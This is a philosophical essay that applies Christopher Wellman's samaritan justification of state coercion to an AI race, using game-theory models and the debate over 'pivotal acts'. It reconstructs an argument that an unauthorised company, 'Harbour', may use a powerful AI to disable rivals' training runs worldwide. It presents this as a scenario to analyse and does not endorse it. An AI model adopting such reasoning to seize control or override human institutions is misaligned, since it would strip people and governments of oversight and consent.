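# Samaritan Justifications of Coercion and the Rescue of Humanity from an AI Race

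## The question: coercion, consent and the AI race

A samaritan justification of coercion holds that one may use force, or the threat of it, to make people act without their consent, provided that this is the only way to rescue someone from serious peril and that it puts no unreasonable burden on anyone. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman uses this idea to defend the state. He argues that a government may make people obey laws they never agreed to, because without a government everyone would be in danger from everyone else. Wellman and Simmons (2005) take opposite sides in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, with A. John Simmons maintaining that no existing state is legitimate.

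Wellman wrote about states, but his reasoning might also apply to an AI race. Suppose that several companies and governments are competing to build ever more capable artificial intelligence, each cutting back on safety because the others may, and that the race could end in catastrophe for billions of people who have no part in it. May someone whom nobody appointed force everyone to stop? A limited search found no published text that explicitly applies Wellman's theory to this question, so the application here is a reconstruction.

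Public argument about the race has so far centred on voluntary restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival firms voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and identify an obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Someone able to make all the firms slow down at once would remove that obstacle, but without asking for their consent.

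### Permission, duty and the right to rule

"Having the authority" to stop the race can mean being justified in using coercion, having the power to impose duties, or having the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* entry separates these three, and an agent may have one without the others.

Someone with a permission to coerce does no wrong by using force. A party guest may wrestle the car keys from a friend who is too drunk to drive, but this does not give the friend a duty to obey the guest. The encyclopedia gives the examples of a justified military occupation and a prisoner-of-war camp. Prisoners comply to avoid punishment, but they often have no duty to obey and may even be justified in trying to escape, though the guards may be right to hold them.

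A duty to comply falls on the person who receives the instruction. If a driver finds a crash just past a blind bend and waves oncoming cars to a halt, the other drivers ought to stop, even though he has no official authority. They owe this to the injured people on the road rather than to him, and they would have no duty to hand over their wallets if he demanded them.

A right to rule is a standing right to issue commands that others must obey because of who issued them. When a baseball umpire calls a runner out, the players have to accept the call even if the umpire misjudged the play, while a spectator with a better view has no such power. Philosophers call the duty to obey such commands content-independent because it depends on their source, not on their merits. The man at the crash site had no right of this kind, because drivers had reason to follow his signals only as long as the signals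 made sense.

Many philosophers expect the three to go together. *Farewell to Political Obligation* calls it the traditional view that a legitimate state necessarily has subjects with a duty to obey, and defends a permissive conception of legitimacy against it. A post on the philosophers' blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians uses an invented theory, "pacifist democracy", to show that there could also be a duty to obey without a right to use force. On this theory, everyone ought to obey a central council, but the council may never use force on those who don't. The theory is consistent, even if it may be false.

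Wellman uses "legitimacy" to mean only the moral permission to coerce. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), Simmons uses it to mean a state's exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them obeyed, and to enforce them. He uses this stronger sense because, as he points out in *Political Obligation and Authority*, actual states claim obedience and support, not merely the sort of right to control that a zookeeper might have over the animals. So an argument could establish the permission to coerce without establishing the right Simmons describes.

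A permission to use coercion to stop an AI race might cover disabling a data centre on a particular night. It would not by itself oblige the engineers to hand over their work, make it wrong for them to repair the damage, or give the attacker a say over who may build AI the following year.

### Why consent and benefit fall short

Consent could supply all three. A patient who agrees to surgery gives the surgeon permission to cut, a borrower who signs a loan takes on a duty to repay, and a player who joins a league accepts the umpire's authority. If the people of a country had agreed to their government in the same way, their consent would largely explain all three.

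Hardly anyone has expressly consented to be governed, though immigrants who swear an oath of citizenship may count as having done so. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people consent tacitly just by being within a government's territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* entry recounts David Hume's reply that one might as well say a man consents to obey a ship's captain when he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by leaping into the sea and drowning. Simmons thinks voting doesn't bind people either, because they vote on the assumption that they are bound whether they vote or not.

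That leaves hypothetical consent, the agreement that reasonable people would give if asked. Ronald Dworkin's influential objection is that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Simmons gives the example of a property I would gladly have bought last year had I known it was for sale. It does not follow that I now owe you the price. He adds that an appeal to what ideal people would accept is really an appeal to the state's good qualities, expressed in the language of consent. Consent theory still has defenders, and Simmons himself allows that a state based on free and actual agreement could be legitimate, but he argues that existing states are not based on such agreement.

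States keep the peace, build roads and settle disputes, and people who enjoy these benefits might owe compliance in return. Simmons considers two versions of this argument. The first appeals to gratitude and holds that whoever receives a large benefit owes a fitting return. But a benefactor does not get to decide what the return will be, and states do decide this when they write laws and send tax bills. The second appeals to fairness and holds that people who profit from a joint scheme should do their share rather than free ride on the others. That seems right for a small club whose members have joined it. But most citizens receive the state's benefits without ever having had a real chance to accept or decline them, so it is hard to call them cheats.

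Simmons argues that an insurance company does not gain a right to have you as a client by being efficient, honest and useful to all its clients, or even by making the world better. He thinks unsolicited kindness gives no right to direct or coerce the person who receives it, and he sees no reason why a state should be different.

The argument applies to AI with little change. Whoever ended a dangerous race might do humanity more good than any insurer or government ever did, but if Simmons is right, the size of that good would give them no claim on anyone. They could not appeal to consent either, since nobody has the means to ask eight billion people. A samaritan justification has to rest instead on the peril itself and the lack of any gentler way out of it.

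### How a race endangers people outside it

Two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and rushing. The numbers below are invented. Each score is how well a developer does if no catastrophe occurs, and each percentage is the chance of a catastrophe for everyone.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 8, B 8; catastrophe 2% | A 2, B 10; catastrophe 10% |
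| **A rushes** | A 10, B 2; catastrophe 10% | A 4, B 4; catastrophe 20% |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by being careful and 10 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by being careful and 4 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 4 each, when both could have had 8. Each side's decision to rush raises its own payoff by 2 and lowers its rival's by 6. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

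The rest of humanity has no move in the table, though its chance of suffering a catastrophe rises from 2% to 20%. Officials on either side might well accept such odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a future race could push them to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control over the technology if falling behind a rival seemed worse. People outside the race have not consented to it, so anyone who objects that a rescuer would stop it by force without their consent has the same objection to the racers.

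*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of such a race. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a ceiling, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is a success with probability *s* and otherwise a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

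If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is above 1. This is the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone. When μ is 1 and enmity *e* is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the enmity between two teams is halved, both choose total safety. If the two hostile teams instead learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster in the model rises to two thirds, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut precautions to stay ahead.

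Later models let the race unfold over time. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread, to model competition between slower developers who take safety precautions and faster ones who skip them and risk a setback. More recent papers reach different conclusions about whether greater danger slows the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that developers race however large the potential catastrophe, because it would harm leader and follower alike and so cancels out when each compares its options. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater risk can slow a race between two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In their main model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and the firms hold back when it is high. In between, either can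 happen.

The invented table can show what is at stake in that disagreement. If a developer scores a catastrophe as zero, losing only its winnings, rushing still has the better average score: 9 against 7.84 when the rival is careful, and 3.2 against 1.8 when the rival rushes. If it scores a catastrophe as minus 100, being careful is better in both cases, by 5.84 to −1 and by −8.2 to −16.8. A developer who fears disaster enough, and believes that its own restraint makes disaster less likely, does not face a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deny on broader grounds that the real contest is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing overrate the prize and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If they are right, persuasion could achieve much of what a rescuer would want to achieve by force.

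### Who might step in, and on whose behalf

A steward is anyone who takes control of advanced AI, or of who may build it, and claims to hold that control for the good of others. The leading AI company could use its own systems to disable its rivals' systems, or threaten to. A state could seize the computers on its own soil and threaten those abroad. A coalition of states could agree on limits among themselves and impose them on everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

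A steward is unauthorised if neither the people it coerces nor any institution entitled to act for them has appointed it. The test applies person by person. Simmons similarly says that, on Locke's account, a state may be legitimate with respect to some of its subjects and not others. Shareholders appoint a company's directors to run it, but nobody appoints them to police its competitors. An elected government may have a mandate from its own citizens to shut down a laboratory at home, if an election can confer one, but it has none from the engineers whose laboratory it bombs abroad. A treaty between two powers gives each a claim on the other, but none on a developer in a third country. Claiming to act for humanity does not authorise a steward, because humanity has no institution that could have appointed it.

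A steward's lack of appointment doesn't settle whether the coercion is justified. Nobody appointed the guest who took the car keys, and few people would want the guest to have waited for an appointment. But the guest can give the keys back in the morning. A steward who stops an AI race has to keep it stopped for as long as somebody could start it again, which may mean holding power over other people for years.

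## Wellman's argument that states rescue us from one another

States hold power for years over people, most of whom never appointed them. Wellman thinks a rescue can justify this. He made the argument in a 1996 article, *Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy*, developed it in 2001 in *Toward a Liberal Theory of Political Obligation*, and restated it in his half of the 2005 book with Simmons.

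In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Wellman recalls being baffled, at about age ten, by a bumper sticker that read "Taxation is slavery!" Years later he found the comparison surprisingly hard to refute. A slave owner forces people to work for her, and a state that takes a third of someone's income by threat looks rather like an owner who enslaves people for a third of their working lives. The benefits of government don't settle the matter, because a slave owner also feeds and houses her slaves. It doesn't help that citizens may be content, because slavery would be wrong even if the slaves were happy with it.

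Both cases involve coercion without consent, so Wellman puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes that some states are legitimate. Like Simmons, he thinks that neither consent nor the benefits people receive can meet that burden.

### The three claims

Wellman's own defence of the state depends on three claims:

1. States supply vitally important benefits.
2. Nobody could have these benefits without states.
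3. States can supply them without imposing unreasonable costs on the people they coerce.

Wellman needs all three claims. If states did nothing important, there would be no emergency to justify their use of force. If people could live safely without a state, the force would be unnecessary. And if the burden on people were too great, it would be wrong to impose it even in an emergency. The first two claims are mostly predictions about what would happen if the state disappeared. The third is partly a moral claim, as Wellman acknowledges, because calling a burden reasonable means that nobody could rightly refuse to bear it.

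### Life without a state

Wellman asks his readers to imagine that their state has completely disappeared. He expects chaos except in small communities where everybody knows everybody else, and he thinks almost nobody lives in one. He thinks even well-meaning, rational people would endanger one another, for three reasons.

One problem is that people without a state would have no settled rules. Suppose everybody agrees that people have a right to the fruits of their labour. This tells us who owns a fish caught in the ocean, but few modern possessions come from one person's labour alone. A baker might rent an oven, buy flour on credit and pay a neighbour to sell the bread. If the neighbour runs off the road and ruins the batch, the four people involved could all believe in the right to the fruits of their labour and still sincerely disagree about who has to bear the loss. People care a great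 deal about property, especially when they believe they are in the right, and Wellman expects many such disputes to end in violence.

Another reason is that nobody would reliably enforce the rules people did agree on. Some people commit crimes despite police and prisons, and Wellman expects many more crimes without them. As evidence, he cites what has happened in virtually every case where a natural or social upheaval has put the police out of action, even briefly. Thieves may be few, but they change how everybody else behaves. Victims who can't get justice may take from others to make up for their losses. People who have lost nothing yet stop making things that are easy to steal and spend their time on defence, or even on striking first. As they produce less, the goods already in circulation become more tempting to steal.

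The last reason is that victims would have to judge their own cases. Anger makes them quicker to decide who is guilty, and their stake in the outcome makes them punish too harshly. Even a victim who punishes the right person by the right amount may not end the dispute, because the offender may honestly believe that she did nothing wrong or that the penalty was excessive. In Wellman's example, Jane punishes Jennifer for a crime. If Jennifer is innocent or was punished too harshly, or merely thinks so, her friends and family will want revenge on Jane. Jane's side sees the original punishment as fair, so it will treat the revenge as a new crime and retaliate.

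These troubles make each other worse in what Wellman calls a "vicious cycle". Vague rules produce more quarrels in which both sides feel wronged. Without police, the parties have to settle these quarrels themselves, and without a judge, each attempt starts another quarrel. The feuds frighten the neighbours into arming themselves. A peaceable person can foresee this and arm herself before anybody has harmed her, much as a cautious AI developer may speed up because it expects its rivals to.

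The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes described life without a common power as "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Wellman accepts this general picture, while granting that one can quibble with the details. His evidence is limited because a city whose police have just vanished shows how people behave when they have had no time to prepare. It may be weaker evidence about a society that has lived without a state for generations and developed its own customs. But Wellman's argument requires only that the state of nature be seriously dangerous for most people, not that it be as bad as Hobbes thought. He readily admits that some rugged individualist might prefer it.

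### Why private protection would not be enough

The second of Wellman's three claims, that nobody could have the benefits without a state, has drawn the most criticism from anarchists. David Friedman, Bruce Benson and Randy Barnett, among others, think private businesses could do the important work of government. On this view, people who wanted protection would buy it from an agency, as they now buy insurance, and those who didn't would go without.

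Renzo (2008) sets out Wellman's reply in *Duties of Samaritanism and Political Obligation*. Not everyone would subscribe to a private agency, so no agency could settle a common set of rules, enforce them on everybody or judge disputes impartially. Each agency's business would also be to protect its own clients, not to find a just solution for both sides. If Jane and Jennifer are feuding and each pays a different agency, their feud now involves two organisations with staff and weapons, each hired to take its client's side. Wellman concludes that private agencies would reproduce the conflicts between their clients on a larger scale.

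A defender of the agencies could answer that fighting is expensive, so two firms would both do better by agreeing in advance on an arbitrator. This seems a good answer as far as it goes, but the agreement would bind only the firms that signed it and their clients, and perhaps only while the strongest firm found it profitable. If the firms imposed the arbitrator's decisions on everybody in the area, including people who had never subscribed, they would be coercing people without consent, which they were meant to avoid. So Wellman's argument is stronger against agencies that merely compete than against agencies that have found a stable way to cooperate. His argument does not settle how often agencies would find one, which is an empirical question.

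### The commandeered car

Even if only the state can keep people safe from one another, it does not follow that the state may coerce them. Wellman fills this gap with an example. Amy has a seizure and will die unless Beth takes her to the nearest hospital immediately. The only car nearby belongs to Cathy, who isn't around. Most people would say that Beth may take the car.

This is the version in the 2005 book. In the 2001 article, Beth has the heart attack, and her friend Alice drives her to hospital in Carolyn's unlocked car, which she later returns with an apologetic note. Both versions make the same point. In the book, Cathy normally has the right to decide who drives her car, so Beth would usually wrong her by taking it, but Wellman thinks the threat to Amy's life outweighs that right. He is applying the samaritan principle, which underlies any samaritan justification and has the conditions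 of serious peril, necessity and reasonable cost.

Changing the facts one at a time shows what each part of the principle does. Suppose first that Amy is late for a concert instead of ill. Beth may not take the car, however much Amy wants to go, because Amy is not in serious peril.

If Amy is dying but there is a taxi at the kerb, Wellman says that Beth may not take Cathy's car. Amy's need is just as great as before, and taking the car would harm Cathy no more than before, but Beth can now save her friend without overriding anybody's rights. The necessity condition permits overriding rights only when the rescue requires it. This is why so much depends on the argument about private agencies. If they could keep the peace, the state's coercion would be unnecessary, and Wellman's argument would not justify it.

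Then suppose there is no taxi and Beth can save Amy only by chopping off one of Cathy's arms. Beth may not do it, even though most people would agree that losing an arm is less bad than losing a life. So the samaritan principle can't simply be a rule for producing the best overall result. It limits what one person may have to suffer for another's rescue.

Sacrifices between lending a car and losing an arm are harder to judge. Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, asks what we would think if the car were never returned. He doubts that one woman's heart attack could require another to give up her car, and he points out that taxes and military service are much greater burdens than lending one. Wellman's critics have pressed him hard on the size of these burdens, and the car case alone can't resolve the dispute.

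Finally, suppose that Cathy is standing beside the car and says no. In the original story she neither agreed nor objected, whereas plenty of citizens do object to what their state makes them do. Renzo, who criticizes the theory on other grounds, thinks Beth may still take the car. That seems right when the person who refuses is the car's owner. Whether Amy could refuse to be taken to hospital is a further question.

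Wellman thinks that a state is in roughly the same position toward its citizens as Beth is toward Cathy. It uses people's money and restricts their freedom without asking them, and it may do so because this is the only way to prevent a disaster and the burden on each of them is not unreasonable.

### The bus assembled from parts

In the car case, only Cathy gives anything up, and she gets nothing back from the rescue, whereas a state takes something from everybody and protects everybody. In 2001 Wellman therefore added a second case, which he considered closer to the way states work. A group of people needs a bus to escape from some danger. No bus is available, but Alice, Beth and Carolyn each own part of one. According to Wellman, a mechanic may take the parts and put the bus together, and a state may force the three women to hand over their parts.

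In this case no single woman could rescue the group by giving up her own part. If Alice offers hers and the others refuse, she has given it up for nothing. The same is true of obeying rules in a state of nature. Someone who puts down her weapons while her neighbours keep theirs makes herself easier to rob without making anyone safer. Just as the mechanic needs all the parts, the state needs general compliance. Wellman therefore thinks a government can't coerce only those who have agreed to it, because it could not function effectively without uniformly coercing virtually everyone in its territory.

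The word "virtually" matters. Suppose that Carolyn's part is a wing mirror, and the bus will run without it. On a strict reading of the necessity condition, the mechanic may not take it from her by force. In a country of fifty million people, nearly everyone's contribution is like the mirror, because the state would survive if any one of them stopped paying taxes. Wellman defends coercion by arguing that the uniform policy is necessary even if each separate application of it is not. A state that let off everyone whose contribution it could spare would soon have to let off nearly everyone. That is a fair defense of a rule that officials have to apply to millions of people, but it does not yet show that Carolyn does wrong if she quietly keeps her mirror.

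### Coercion for the sake of others

Wellman objects to justifying coercion by its benefits to the person coerced, mainly because he finds this paternalistic. It would let a state force someone to do something for her own good, and he thinks people have a right to choose whether and how others benefit them. His own theory also rests on the benefits of the state, but it justifies coercing each person by the benefits to others. The state may coerce Alice because of the danger to Beth, Carolyn and everybody else, and it may coerce Beth because of the danger to Alice, Carolyn and everybody else. The same reasoning applies to each member of the population, so everyone benefits.

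Suppose, in the bus example, that Alice would rather stay behind and take her chances. The mechanic may still take her part to fix the bus, since Beth and Carolyn will die without it. But the samaritan principle doesn't justify forcing her on board, because the bus will run just as well without her and he would be doing it for her own sake. In a 1996 discussion, Wellman accordingly based the principle on the benefit an act brings to others, whereas Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, based samaritan duties on preventing harm.

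In a passage quoted in the introductory blog post *Political & Legal Obligation* (2009), Wellman insists that a state may coerce him even if he gets no benefit from it and would prefer the state of nature. He argues that the state can rescue anyone within its borders only by coercing everyone there uniformly. A rugged individualist therefore doesn't refute the theory by showing that she would be better off alone. Her neighbours would still be in danger from lawlessness, and her refusal to follow common rules would contribute to it.

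Wellman does appeal to the benefits people receive when he argues that the costs of citizenship are not unreasonable. In a footnote to the 2001 article, he says that one should subtract the benefits from the burdens. The woman who gives up her bus part, for example, gets a much more valuable seat on the bus. Klosko objects that this brings back the paternalism Wellman wanted to get rid of, since it defends coercion by citing what the coerced people themselves gain. One could reply that the seat is not the reason for taking the part and only reduces what the woman loses. This reply works for a woman who wants the seat, but it is not clear why a seat she will never use should compensate a woman who would rather stay behind.

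### From permission to duty

So far the argument supports only a permission to coerce. On Wellman's view, this means citizens have no right against being coerced, but it does not yet give them a duty to obey.

In *Doing One's Fair Share*, a chapter of the 2005 book, Wellman argues that the peril of others can create duties as well as permissions. Because Amy is dying, Beth has a duty to drive her to the hospital, and Cathy has a duty to lend the car. He adds that these duties are less controversial than a right to coerce others in order to rescue someone. Many people who would hesitate to take a stranger's car are sure that the stranger ought to lend it.

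The state can't rescue anybody unless people obey the law, but Renzo explains why this doesn't give each person a samaritan duty to obey. The state needs people in general to comply, and one person's compliance typically makes no difference. If a shopkeeper hides part of her takings from the tax office, the country does not slide back into the state of nature. Cathy's car was Amy's only chance of survival, whereas nobody's rescue depends on the shopkeeper's taxes. So the samaritan principle explains why she may be made to pay, but it can't by itself explain why she ought to.

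Wellman adds a principle of fairness to close this gap. He describes states as nothing more than their members' "coerced coordination". When fewer people comply, the burden on the rest gets heavier, and he thinks everyone ought to carry a fair share. Suppose a tree has fallen on a man and ten passers-by could lift it, though eight would be enough. If two walk away, the man will still be saved, but the two have left the others to do a job that all ten were equally responsible for. The publisher's description of the book by Wellman and Simmons also presents obedience as each person's fair share of a "communal samaritan chore".

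Wellman also rejects the fairness argument that Simmons attacks, which starts from the benefits people receive. His own version starts from a task that people already have a duty to do. The passers-by must share the lifting fairly because each already had a duty to help the man under the tree, and none of them can excuse himself by saying he never asked for anything.

Renzo is inclined to agree with Simmons that fairness binds only willing participants, though he grants Wellman's version for the sake of argument. The tree example does suggest that people can owe each other a fair division of work before they have agreed to anything. But everybody at the scene can see what has to be done and when it will be finished, whereas a legal code contains thousands of rules, many of which have little to do with keeping people safe from one another. It is less obvious that someone who breaks one of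 those rules has shirked her share of a rescue.

Wellman imagines five neighbours who contribute enormously to rescuing others but disobey the law when it gets in the way of that work, for example by not paying taxes. Although they are hardly selfish, he calls them free riders, because they enjoy the freedom to decide for themselves how to help, which the rest of us would like too. They can have it only because most people give it up. If everyone spent their taxes on the cause they cared about most, there would be no state left to keep the peace.

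Wellman thinks this problem does not arise in the same way with famine. Money can feed the hungry no matter who gives it, so an aid charity doesn't need any particular person's money and may not force her to donate. Peace in a territory, however, depends on the people who live there following the same rules. This is also why he thinks people owe compliance to their own state and can't discharge the duty by supporting another one.

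Renzo raises two difficulties for this use of fairness. The first concerns the five neighbours. Wellman seems to allow that a state could function if a few of its citizens chose for themselves how to help. If so, a state could excuse a few people from the duty to obey by lottery, and the winners would not be treating anybody unfairly, because everybody had the same chance of winning. Renzo suggests that Wellman should probably consider this, though it would leave only most people, not all, with a duty to obey.

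The second difficulty is deeper. Suppose an Italian secretly evades his taxes and sends the money to people abroad who are in far greater danger than the poor in Italy. He is sure that more people will survive as a result and that the Italian state will not notice the loss. Fairness requires him to pay his taxes like everyone else. But the samaritan principle seems to require him to send the money abroad, and that principle is the foundation of Wellman's theory, while fairness has a supporting role. Renzo asks why Wellman should not accept free riding when a rescue justifies it. To maintain that this man must pay, Wellman has to hold that a fair division of work among rescuers can matter more than the number of people they rescue.

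## The case for a steward who coerces to end the race

Put an AI race in the place of the state of nature, and Wellman's defence of the state becomes a defence of a steward. This argument is a reconstruction, since the limited search found nobody who makes it in Wellman's terms. It has five premises:

1. The race puts everyone in serious peril, including people who have no part in it.
2. No developer can end the peril by stopping alone.
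3. A body able to bind every developer could end it, and nothing gentler would.
4. What this body would have to take from each person is small beside the danger.
5. One may do what is necessary to rescue people from serious peril, even without their consent, if this puts no unreasonable cost on anyone.

If all five are true, such a body may coerce the developers without asking them first.

### From the state of nature to the race

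In the invented table of two developers, the race raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 20%. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, those extra 18 points would mean an expected loss of more than 1.4 billion lives. Even an added risk of one in a thousand would mean an expected loss of eight million. Wellman's state of nature is dangerous for most people but would not kill everyone. A defender of the steward can therefore accept a fairly low probability of disaster and still claim that the peril is as serious as the one Wellman describes.

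One company cannot remove the risk of catastrophe by stopping on its own. If A becomes careful while B keeps rushing, the risk falls only from 20% to 10%, and A's score falls from 4 to 2. A careful company that withdrew might also leave the lead to a careless one.

A body that could bind all the developers would remove this obstacle, and the case for such a steward is in one way stronger than the case for a state. Wellman has to explain why a state may force people to contribute when it could easily spare any one of them. But if nine large AI developers stop and a tenth carries on, the tenth may cause the catastrophe by itself. It is therefore necessary to coerce each one, and the steward doesn't have to appeal to the usefulness of a uniform policy.

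The same fact helps with the step from permission to duty. Renzo objected that one citizen's obedience makes no difference to whether the state can rescue anybody. One leading developer's restraint could make a great difference, so the developer may have a samaritan duty to stop, even without Wellman's principle of fairness. But it would owe this duty to the people it endangers, not to the steward.

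The losses from stopping would fall mainly on the developers and their investors. A training run is the process, often lasting weeks or months, in which a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to turn data into a working AI model. A company whose run is cut short loses money and time. Everyone else might have to wait longer for new medicines and other benefits of the next models. These losses could be large, but they look more like lending a car than losing an arm. Wellman would also subtract what the coerced people gain, and the developers are among the people saved. The developers also help to create the danger, whereas Cathy had nothing to do with Amy's seizure, and it takes less to justify coercing someone who creates a danger, such as a drunk driver, than a bystander.

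Wellman applies the same moral principle to states. His reason, in a passage that Klosko quotes, is that the peril of others can outweigh "the presumption in favor of each individual's dominion over her own affairs". This reason doesn't depend on the rescuer being a state. If Amy's seizure can outweigh Cathy's control of her car, then a danger to eight billion people can presumably outweigh a company's control of its computers.

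### A running case: Harbour

Suppose that a company called Harbour is about a year ahead of its rivals and has an AI system that can find and disable large training runs anywhere in the world. Harbour uses it to stop every large run except its own, without hurting anyone, and announces that it will disable any new one. Smaller systems and existing products keep working. Harbour promises to hand over this control once safety research has caught up and there is a body fit to take over. It did not ask its rivals, any government or the public beforehand.

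To give the argument its best chance, suppose also that the danger is real, that Harbour means to keep its promise, and that its AI does what the company intends. In practice, each of these assumptions would be open to doubt, and Harbour's own word would be poor evidence for any of them.

Harbour is unauthorised, like any company that sets out to police its competitors. It coerces its rivals by force over the weekend and by threat from Monday on. The weekend looks most like Beth's drive to the hospital. The ban has no fixed end, and even if the samaritan principle covers the weekend, it may not cover everything Harbour does afterwards.

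### People who have come close to the view

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, opposes plans like Harbour's, but in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he set out an argument he kept hearing for them. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. According to the argument, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers take great care to align it, which means making it reliably act on human values. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets the other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

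Critch accepts the danger and largely accepts the claim about the other projects, but he rejects the conclusion. His main reply is that the first group could show outsiders what its AI can do and let them help regulate it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he prefers that many people and institutions make the change. But he also reports having met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that AGI companies should shut down the others by force "because otherwise it won't get done".

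That is the necessity condition in everyday words. But the argument Critch's acquaintances gave him is incomplete, because it sets no limit on what the first group may do to the others and gives no moral principle by which the danger justifies force. The samaritan version supplies both. It also concludes only that the first group may act, whereas the acquaintances thought it should.

#### The pivotal act

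People in these discussions often call such an action a "pivotal act". The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definition from 2015: "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

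Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, one that people should take special care not to stretch. When people learned that a project mattered less than they had hoped, he expected them to be tempted to argue that it was still relevant. A machine that told mathematicians which statements they can prove would advance mathematics, which can help research on AI safety. But the machine would be one influence among a great many, so using it would not be a pivotal act. An AI that copied human researchers into computers might qualify, because the copies would not exist without it and could spend decades or centuries working on safety without being rushed.

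A pivotal act does not have to involve force, since copying willing researchers would coerce nobody. But in the discussion of Critch's post, many people used the term to mean shutting down all rival AGI projects, and this narrower sense is the one that matters for a steward.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* also objects to using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can be enough if somebody has a plan for using the time. On either view, Harbour's weekend would not be a pivotal act by itself, because the rivals could start again. The weekend and the ban together might be, if researchers used the time to make AI safe. If Harbour does too little, it only postpones the danger, but if it does more than the rescue requires, it breaks the necessity condition. It can't know at the start how many years of control the rescue will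 require.

#### Why Yudkowsky thinks weak measures fail

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that nothing much gentler than a pivotal act would work, because the chips for training AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He predicted that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful groups held back together, they would gain time, but weaker groups would eventually catch up unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

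He also thinks building only weak, harmless AI is no use. A sponge is safe, he remarks, but building one won't prevent a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. He doesn't expect a weak AI to be able to stop the competitor either. If stopping everybody else were easy enough for a weak system, people could do it now without waiting for AI. It is hard because the others don't want to stop and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. So the job needs an AI that can do things people can't work out for themselves, and an AI that powerful is itself dangerous.

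His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a slightly exaggerated measure of how powerful the AI would have to be.

Yudkowsky therefore strongly supports the premises that the race endangers everyone and that nobody can end it by stopping alone. But he doesn't think a real Harbour could carry out the rescue, because developers are not on course to build an AI that could do it without killing everyone. If they could come close, he would accept an AI that did the job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

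This shows that whether a rescue's cost is reasonable depends on how great the danger is. Yudkowsky believes that everyone will almost certainly die on the present course. If the risk from the rescue fell evenly on eight billion people, each person's chance of being killed by it would be about 56% at worst, which is terrible but better than near certainty. If the danger from the race were instead 20%, as in the invented table, the same rescue could nearly triple each person's risk, which is not a reasonable cost. A steward with Yudkowsky's beliefs and a steward with more moderate ones might therefore apply the same samaritan principle and disagree about whether it permits the rescue.

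#### If you find yourself able to act

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, defended a more cautious view in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but he suggested that someone who happens to be able to carry one out should perhaps do it. Few people will ever be in that position, and anyone who is can learn something from it. Her AI can destroy every competing project, so AI must be advancing very fast, and others are probably close behind her. Existing regulation must also be inadequate, because it did not stop her.

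Alexander wanted people to accept the norm that a good person in this position should take the opportunity. He doubted this would speed up the race, because bad people who want power can seize it whatever the norm is, and good people would have no reason to race each other if they were just as happy for another good person to get there first. He admitted that sorting people into good and bad was simplistic, but didn't think a more realistic picture would change much.

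His rescuer resembles Beth, who didn't plan to take anyone's car. Harbour resembles her less, because it gained its lead by racing and so helped create the danger. Alexander's point about regulation also seems hasty. Even if the law failed to stop the first company, it might stop the second once governments had seen what the first could do.

He did worry that someone might act without being sure that her own AI was safe. He thought an ordinary comparison of risks could deal with this, and asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be biased in making it. Wellman's account of the state of nature suggests a reason, since he expects people to judge badly in their own cases, and Harbour would be comparing the danger of its rivals' AI with the danger of its own.

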